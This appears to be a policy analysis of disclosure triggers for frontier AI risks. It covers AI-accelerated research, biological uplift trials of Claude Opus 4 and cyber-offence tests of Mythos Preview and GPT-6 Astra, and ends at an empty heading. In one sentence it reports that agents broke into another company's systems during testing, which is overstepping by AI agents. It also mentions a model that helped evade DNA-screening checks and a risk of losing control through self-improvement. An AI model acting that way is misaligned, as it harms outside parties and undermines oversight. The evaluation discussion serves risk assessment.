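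This figure depends heavily on the earlier period used for comparison. That period begins almost exactly at the breakpoint Ho and colleagues found, so METR was comparing the latest pace with one that had recently increased. If both estimates are right, progress is now about 3.7 times as fast as before spring 2024, though this is rough because it multiplies results from two different indices. The policy's wording, "the fastest sustained rate" in Cotra's summary, also suggests using the faster baseline. Once chosen, the baseline must stay fixed, because if a rule compared each year with the year before, a developer that doubled its pace and kept it there would set off the trigger only once.

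METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

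Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Cotra notes that it told investors in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an updated version of the disclosure document that American law requires before such a sale, followed on 10 November. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that the threshold had already been crossed. If the July models had crossed it, even the warning that Anthropic might soon do so came more than three months late. At 1.9 times the old pace, that delay covers as much progress as used to take about six months or more.

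### Why a general measure suits this danger

Most threat models describe a particular harm, and a high score in mathematics or programming is only indirect evidence that an AI could help cause it. For the accelerated-research threshold, the danger is faster general progress itself. If AI doubles the pace at which models improve, developers have half as long to build safeguards for each new level of ability, and regulators have half as long to respond. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic warns that this might increase the risk of humans losing control, and that securing, monitoring and shaping such systems would matter much more.

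Measures of the work that goes into research are less suitable than the index, which measures the result. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged between 2021 and 2025, but METR estimates that capabilities advance only about twice as fast. The extra code may be less valuable, or progress may depend on things that coding doesn't speed up.

Because of this, however, its slope may show a change in research rather late. Cotra illustrates this with a simple model in which capability grows at rate c from additional training compute and at rate s from better algorithms, which let a developer achieve more with the same compute. Before AI helps, the total rate is s + c. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve at a rate of 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times their old rate. Algorithms would have to improve 3 times as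 fast if the two contributions were equal, and 2.5 times as fast if compute contributed half as much as algorithms.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of progress grows with the square root of each. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast with no extra compute, labour must then be four to nine times as productive. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the required multiple today may be around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, though METR's doubts about such surveys apply here too.

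The same model can also estimate total progress from researchers' productivity. If compute and algorithms had been contributing equally to progress, and AI then makes researchers four times as productive, algorithms improve twice as fast but total progress is only 1.5 times as fast. A trigger set at double the old pace would not be met. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, particularly the equal weights for labour and compute. Still, a regulator that wanted an early warning would probably set the trigger below double, or also ask for evidence about researchers' productivity.

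### Objections to the measure

The result depends on the choice of benchmarks and models. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A single number also does not show differences between developers. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from their general ability, but worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images. A company that chose its own benchmarks could therefore make its progress look faster or slower without falsifying any scores.

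If contamination raised every model's score on the index by the same number of points, the rate of growth would stay the same. But an error that changed over time would distort that rate, for example if developers trained their models more and more closely to the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that such training can inflate scores, and it runs its own evaluations partly to limit the effect of developers choosing which results to report.

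When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep and the 1.9 figure too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores could be distorting the 1.4 figure. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. The index also can't show whether progress on well-specified tasks carries over to open-ended work.

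The cause of a steeper slope is harder to identify, because AI, a human insight or a larger budget could all produce the same slope. In April Anthropic attributed a steeper slope to people, and by November METR was attributing most of one to AI, in both cases using evidence from outside the index. But a duty to disclose may not need to depend on the cause, because a regulator has less time to prepare whenever progress doubles in speed. The developer could report the change first and investigate the cause afterwards. This would produce more false alarms, for instance when a single discovery speeds up a developer's progress for a few months.

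Outsiders cannot reproduce Anthropic's figure because it relies on internal benchmarks and unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could also be explained by a one-off jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. He thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Public benchmark results would therefore have given a weaker and later warning. Any rule based on a developer's rate of progress should cover the models the developer uses internally.

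METR's access only partly solves this problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. Readers can see that METR attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI, but not its reasons or its analysis of bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR could at least disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for its findings, but it acknowledged that criticising them might cost it future access to companies. It also acknowledged that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

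Anthropic's reason for the redactions is reasonable up to a point. Publishing the details could show its rivals how to make faster progress, which could worsen the danger the disclosure was meant to warn about. That is a reason to withhold the details from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator that can keep them confidential. Mowshowitz goes further and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence.

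The threshold's most unusual feature is its use of a forecast. A forecast can provide notice before progress speeds up, whereas measuring a slope takes months of data. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can rerun a benchmark, and informed people have made wrong ones. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A rule that relied on forecasts alone would have missed the acceleration if the forecasters had shared that view.

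A company about to sell shares also has mixed motives for announcing that AI has doubled its rate of progress, because the announcement both warns investors of a risk and advertises the product. Rules could require a developer to record its forecast, the evidence for it and the date by which it expects to observe the doubled rate, so that a regulator could later compare the forecast with the measured slope.

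## Claude Opus 4 and tests of biological uplift

The slope of a general index is evidence of how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers test for that separately. In May 2025, Anthropic's tests of a new model, Claude Opus 4, were inconclusive. The company applied stricter safeguards anyway and said publicly that it had not established that the model needed them.

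### Safety levels and the burden of proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every Claude model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protects its weights, the numbers that make up the model, against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 safeguards have to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. For Opus 4, they included more than 100 security controls and software that monitors requests and answers and blocks a narrow class of weapons-related material.

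Capability thresholds determine which level applies. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2023. The ASL-4 threat model involves substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme.

The burden of proof mattered more in this case than the definitions. Under the policy, an inconclusive test has the same consequence as a positive one. Anthropic must raise its safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

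Most of Anthropic's tests are "rule-out" tests. If a model does badly enough on one, the company can conclude that it is below the threshold. "Rule-in" tests, which aim to show that a model has crossed the threshold, are harder to run and usually involve human participants. Opus 4 did too well for Anthropic to rule out ASL-3, but the company didn't consider the evidence strong enough to rule it in. Anthropic did rule out ASL-4.

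The policy's rule was about safeguards, but applying it led to disclosure. Anthropic explained the decision when it released the model, and its chief scientist told TIME that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make biological weapons (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic published many of its test results in the system card. It withheld some thresholds and scores as too sensitive, but shared the complete assessment with its outside testing partners.

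The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started work on them before it needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but that Anthropic expected near-future models to be increasingly likely to need it. Anthropic called the decision to activate the protections provisional, because it could remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

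### The planning trial

Anthropic's main test with human participants involved planning but no laboratory work. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

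The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, scored 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. The uplift ratio is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it:

uplift ratio = 63% / 25% ≈ 2.5

Anthropic reported ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, presumably using unrounded scores. Deloitte regraded Sonnet 3.7 with its updated rubric, which gave a ratio of 1.53. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

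Opus 4's ratio was therefore on the acceptable side of the line. Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3, and the error ranges support that judgement. If the errors in the two averages are independent, they combine as relative errors:

√((13/25)² + (13/63)²) ≈ 0.56

Calculated on a logarithmic scale, this gives a range of about 1.4 to 4.4 for the ratio. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because its score is small and the calculation divides by it. If the control group had averaged 12%, the bottom of its range, and the Opus 4 group's score had stayed the same, the ratio would have been above 5.

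The same calculation gives Sonnet 4 a range of about 0.95 to 3.0, which also extends past 2.8, so the trial alone could not show that Sonnet 4 was below the limit. The participants had also used an early version that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic had other reasons for releasing Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, including an assessment by Deloitte's biosecurity specialists.

No model could have reached either upper limit in this trial, however dangerous it was, because the control group scored 25%. Even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4, and if raw uplift means the difference between the scores, it could not have exceeded 0.75. Anthropic seems to have based these limits on ones meant for the whole path to a weapon, although the trial was a graded written exercise. A regulator that sets a trigger as a ratio should first check that a strong model could reach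 it, and should ask for both groups' scores as well as the ratio.

The ratio also doesn't measure how much more likely anyone was to succeed, because the rubric gave partial credit and every participant made critical errors. A plan that scores 63% but contains a critical error may be no more useful than one that scores 25%, although its author may be closer to a plan that works.

Anthropic's other biological tests gave mixed results. In two long virology tasks, Opus 4 acted as an agent, working through many steps with software tools. Anthropic had set a rule-out threshold of 50% and a rule-in threshold of 80%, and the model scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, with five attempts at each. On 33 questions about biological weapons, however, it outperformed experts on only 17, short of the threshold of 27. Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had outperformed them on 18. A trigger based on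 those questions would not have been met, and the results would have suggested no change between the two models. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand.

A regulator could not have compared these results with those of other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for the other six developers it covered, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

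### The Virology Capabilities Test

Question sets are cheaper and easier to repeat. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, introduced in 2025. It has 279 questions about laboratory methods and diagnosing failed experiments, and 172 of them require images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In the hardest version, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one.

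Anthropic set its threshold at the experts' average score of 22.1%. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed it, so a disclosure trigger at expert level would have been met at least one release before Opus 4. That would have provided either extra lead time or a false alarm, since Anthropic had decided Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3.

Anthropic called VCT saturated because the models had passed the human score that served as the threshold. The word usually means that scores are near the maximum, and these models were far from it. VCT could still measure differences between models, but it could no longer help rule out danger because every new model was likely to pass.

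A model's own score doesn't show what a beginner could do with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested this by having novices answer VCT and other computer-based biology tests with and without AI. On VCT, they averaged 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI as well. Across all the tests, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The study's figure of 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, while the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5. Novices with AI scored higher on VCT than the experts' published average, which makes the laboratory results more surprising.

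### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research group, tested whether this kind of help works with real equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The models included Claude Opus 4, which had led Anthropic to apply ASL-3.

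The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a stand-in virus that isn't known to cause disease. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed all three. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

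Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The largest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

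The results are easier to compare side by side:

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering VCT questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Writing a plan (Opus 4) | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Completing the core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The ratio falls as the task moves from questions to physical work. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different people and models, and because graded scores differ from success rates. A ratio also has less room to rise when the control group does well, as it did at growing cells. Still, a trigger set at a ratio of 2, for example, would have gone off on the questions and the plans but not on either laboratory measure.

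The trial does not rule out that AI helped. So few people finished the core sequence that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

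Before the results came out, specialists and people with strong forecasting records expected a much larger effect than the study found. They predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. Both figures were far too high, and errors of this size would carry through to any risk estimate that relies on expert opinion.

### Why good answers may not help at the bench

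Benchmark questions are written by experts, who know which details matter. A novice has to realise that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues think this gap may explain much of the difference. A novice may spend days following a wrong suggestion that an expert could discard in seconds.

The models also made mistakes that multiple-choice tests had not revealed. Anthropic had found that Opus 4 matched or beat people on multiple-choice questions about assembling DNA. In the laboratory, participants needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, and the models frequently got these tasks wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

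Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. More skilled users might have done better, but in this trial participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully.

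### Biological ratings in late 2026

The ratings at the two companies have since settled into a similar pattern. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had rated its GPT-5.6 models High for biological and chemical risk. It gave both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, the same rating in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (the level it calls CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2), and it kept the ASL-3 protections.

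A High rating therefore no longer distinguishes a new OpenAI model from the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for High, which broadly concerns helping novices with known threats, from those for Critical, which concerns novel threats or doing the work without people, and lists further assessments for information only. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, shows more clearly which types of test OpenAI uses in this field. They include open-ended questions about protocols, laboratory troubleshooting, knowledge relevant to biological risk, and virology questions with several correct answers. All four are more like VCT than like the laboratory trial.

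Such tests have lost much of their value as evidence that a model is safe. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), Astra scored about 61% on VCT, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%, and far exceeded the median expert on every knowledge test SecureBio ran. It also scored about 61% on a version of VCT with fewer shortcuts to the answer, so shortcuts are less likely to explain the result. These scores exclude questions Astra refused, so they measure what it knows rather than what the public can get from it.

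The tests can still detect change. Astra was about 3 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on VCT and slightly ahead on a test about human pathogens, but it scored lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that there was no distinct step change in biological ability. It delivered preliminary findings four days after getting access to the model.

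SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models tested in this way had refused all of them. A trigger based only on capability would have missed this problem, because Astra was slightly less capable than its predecessor on that test. SecureBio's early access gave OpenAI time to fix the problem before release, and the updated version OpenAI supplied refused every request.

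OpenAI is also trying out harder tests, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of them. In one, the research company Sequitur asked Astra to carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without further instructions. This test is closer to the practical bottlenecks than a question set, although the simulation assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test.

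In another test, two leading pandemic scientists tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. They found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is reassuring about non-specialist attackers, but an expert who asked more precise questions might get further.

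The tests are therefore most mature for the threshold that leading models have already reached. Some tests for the next threshold are still exploratory, and at least one has no agreed limit. Bova and colleagues warn about this shortage of higher-level tests.

### Knowledge, bottlenecks and lead time

Critics object that tests like these measure a model's knowledge, when the real obstacles are practical. Ho and Berg (2025) raised the question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* within weeks of Opus 4's release, and Hong and colleagues cite them on the hands-on skill that benchmarks leave out. Anthropic concedes part of the point, describing written trials as substantially weaker proxies for real attempts, which also depend on skill, materials and persistence. On its research page about biological risk, it adds that a quiz score is not enough and that tests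 should involve real people and closely mirror the threat.

The laboratory trial supports the critics, but it also complicates their account of where the bottlenecks are. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI succeeded. Assembling DNA was much harder than expected, and it depends heavily on analysing sequences and choosing materials. Models could improve at these tasks without any change in the user's manual skill. Anthropic also found that most experts consider hands-on knowledge important, but some think its importance as a barrier may be overstated.

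The reply to the critics is that better evidence comes too late. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025. Active Site ran its trial from June to August and published the results in February 2026, about nine months after the release. If Casper and colleagues' estimate of the open-weight lag is right, models of similar ability might already have been available to download by then. Waiting for someone to cause harm with a model would leave no lead time.

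The trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 could greatly help a novice, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's decision was a false alarm. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it gave participants only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It also tested mid-2025 models, so it is weak evidence about GPT-6.2 or Claude Opus 5.

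For disclosure, the argument about lead time seems stronger than the objection, because telling a regulator that a test was inconclusive is a small burden. But "we cannot rule it out" is a useful warning only until every leading model passes the available tests, after which each new release will produce the same notice. Developers could make these notices more informative by reporting scores with error ranges, and by repeating laboratory trials often enough to learn which scores on the quicker tests correspond to real help.

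## Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and tests of cyber-offence

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory biology. An AI that breaks into a copy of a real program could probably break into the original, and an attempt takes hours instead of weeks. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that a new model's hacking ability was dangerous enough to restrict, Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra in August and September.

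A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system has protections beyond the usual ones.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale. The model could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

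A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, strong security around the model itself, and protection against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

The line between High and Critical is blurred. Before its models reached High, OpenAI said that level included working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which sounds much like Critical. The levels still differ in how many systems the model can attack, how wide a range of flaws it can use, and whether a person has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high.

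OpenAI bases the rating on judgment as well as test scores. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the scores along with any expert assessments. Company leaders make the final decision, overseen by a committee of the board. Under the framework, OpenAI commits to publishing results for major deployments, but not to telling the public about a dangerous capability it finds during development.

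### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic publicly announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access" and says Claude Opus 4.6 had already marked a notable jump in February.

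The partners included Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon's cloud business, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The partners could start looking for flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Everyone else learned that the model existed but could not run it. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who objected to this lack of access and thought it was unclear under what conditions the model had found the flaws and what role people had played.

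The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. These results would have triggered a rule requiring disclosure after the first complete attack, but not one requiring it at an average of 24 steps.

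A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the increase from 3 to 6 between versions on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because a single success shows that the model can complete the range.

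Neither range had defenders who would notice an intruder and respond. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI therefore could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The public had good evidence of a large improvement in April, but little evidence of how the model would perform against such systems, which are the targets that matter most.

### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

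In June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and separated finding vulnerabilities from building exploits for them. An attacker needs both skills, and Anthropic had claimed them together.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single score, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. It then fitted a straight line to models' scores since early 2025 and measured how far Mythos Preview stood above it:

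months ahead = (model's score − score the trend predicts for that date) / monthly rise in the trend

Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The ranges overlap, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview clearly better at building exploits, partly because of its results on newer and harder tests.

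Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks available in April were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't show the difference between the models. A disclosure rule based on those benchmarks could have missed the change, even though they all tested hacking.

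The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, or about 3.6 times the baseline. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and a large enough rise might produce the same increase without better tools. To measure a change in the model's ability, a tester would have to give the old and new models the same budget and the same code.

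Testing Mythos Preview on software that people had already searched thoroughly for flaws gives a rough check of its ability. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried the model. It found one minor vulnerability and produced four false positives, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Mozilla, by contrast, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

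Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's main practical advantage was probably fewer false positives and better judgments of severity. This still matters because it saves people time when they decide what to fix. The alarm was therefore justified for exploits, but Anthropic's broader claim went beyond the public evidence.

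The review appeared 65 days after the announcement, when GPT-5.5 was already on the market. It helps in judging whether the warning was right, but a trigger based on an index like this would have been slow, because others first had to build harder benchmarks and run the models on them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that after GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, AISI put it at a similar level to Mythos Preview. Restricting one company's model gave defenders a few weeks before the public could use something close to that model's early version.

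### Astra from August to September

OpenAI's disclosures about Astra came in stages. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI based this conclusion on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments, but published no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test it.

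Constantin (2026) suggested in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. The pause was narrower than some accounts implied. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, but because of a separate incident in which its agents had broken into another company's systems during testing.

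On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that the company's largest planned training run was on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly rated the model Critical while still working out how to make it safe. In 2025 the company had said that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still describing a revision as future work.

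OpenAI released the model on 3 September, along with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The length of notice depends on which announcement counts as the warning:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced | Cyber test scores | Days before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | None | 27 |
| 18 August | Largest training run on hold | None | 16 |
| 1 September | Rated Critical | ExploitBench and a test on newer flaws | 2 |
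| 3 September | Released with restrictions | System card | 0 |

Even the two days could be counted only in hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to give a release date at its briefing on 1 September. A company preparing its network could not have known whether it had days or months. The first 25 of the 27 days depended on a voluntary announcement, since the framework promised only to publish results when a major model came out.

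OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly but withheld its most advanced hacking abilities. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version could do defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits. A small group of testers had access to more capabilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access to defenders through its Daybreak programme. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

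OpenAI acknowledged that these restrictions would stop some legitimate security work and might interrupt tasks unrelated to hacking, particularly long ones. A false alarm in cybersecurity is therefore more harmful than it first appears, because the people who lose access include those trying to fix the flaws.

### The scores behind the Critical rating

The 100% score on ExploitBench attracted the most attention. This benchmark gives a model descriptions of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to build an exploit for each one and is scored on how many of 16 increasingly serious levels of control it gains. In June, less than three months before ExploitBench was saturated, Epoch AI had listed it among the new tests that could still distinguish between models.

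OpenAI suspected that the vulnerabilities might be in Astra's training data. So it built another test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that had become public between June and August. OpenAI reported the following results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 21.5 |
| 20 newer vulnerabilities | 11.5% | 39.0% | 27.5 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 12.1 |

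A rule requiring a report after a 25-point gain would not have covered Astra's gain on ExploitBench, but it would have covered the model's gain on the newer vulnerabilities, where Astra succeeded more than three times as often as its predecessor.

The fall from 100% to 39% does not show how much Astra had memorised. ExploitBench includes only vulnerabilities that its makers know or strongly suspect an attacker could exploit fully, whereas full exploitation may be impossible for some of the 20 newer ones. The newer test also counts only full success, so Sol's two scores are not on the same scale. With just 20 vulnerabilities, the margin of error on Astra's 39% could be up to 21 points either way. Still, during this test Astra found and used two zero-days, which it cannot have memorised from published reports.

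ExploitGym is larger, with 898 real vulnerabilities, but its makers told Epoch AI that probably only 60–70% of them can be fully exploited. If OpenAI used the same settings, Astra's 42.4% is between 61% and 71% of the highest possible score. A regulator that didn't know about this ceiling would think the model was further from saturating the test than it was.

None of these three benchmarks directly tests the definition of Critical. They mostly give the model a known flaw, while the definition requires it to find new ones in many hardened systems. OpenAI relied on expert assessments for that part. In these, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits for both. This is much closer to the threat model, though two targets may not count as "many".

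Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on testing, reached a more qualified conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several zero-days, including some in widely used software, but neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. Irregular considered Astra a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but said the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

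That finding is hard to reconcile with a Critical rating, unless "fully hardened" means something stricter than "hardened". OpenAI's experts may also have elicited better performance from the model. Irregular's predictions of difficulty were unreliable, since Astra solved 39% of the challenges predicted to be hard and only 30% of the medium ones. A threshold such as "solves most hard challenges" would depend on those predictions.

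### Zero Energy

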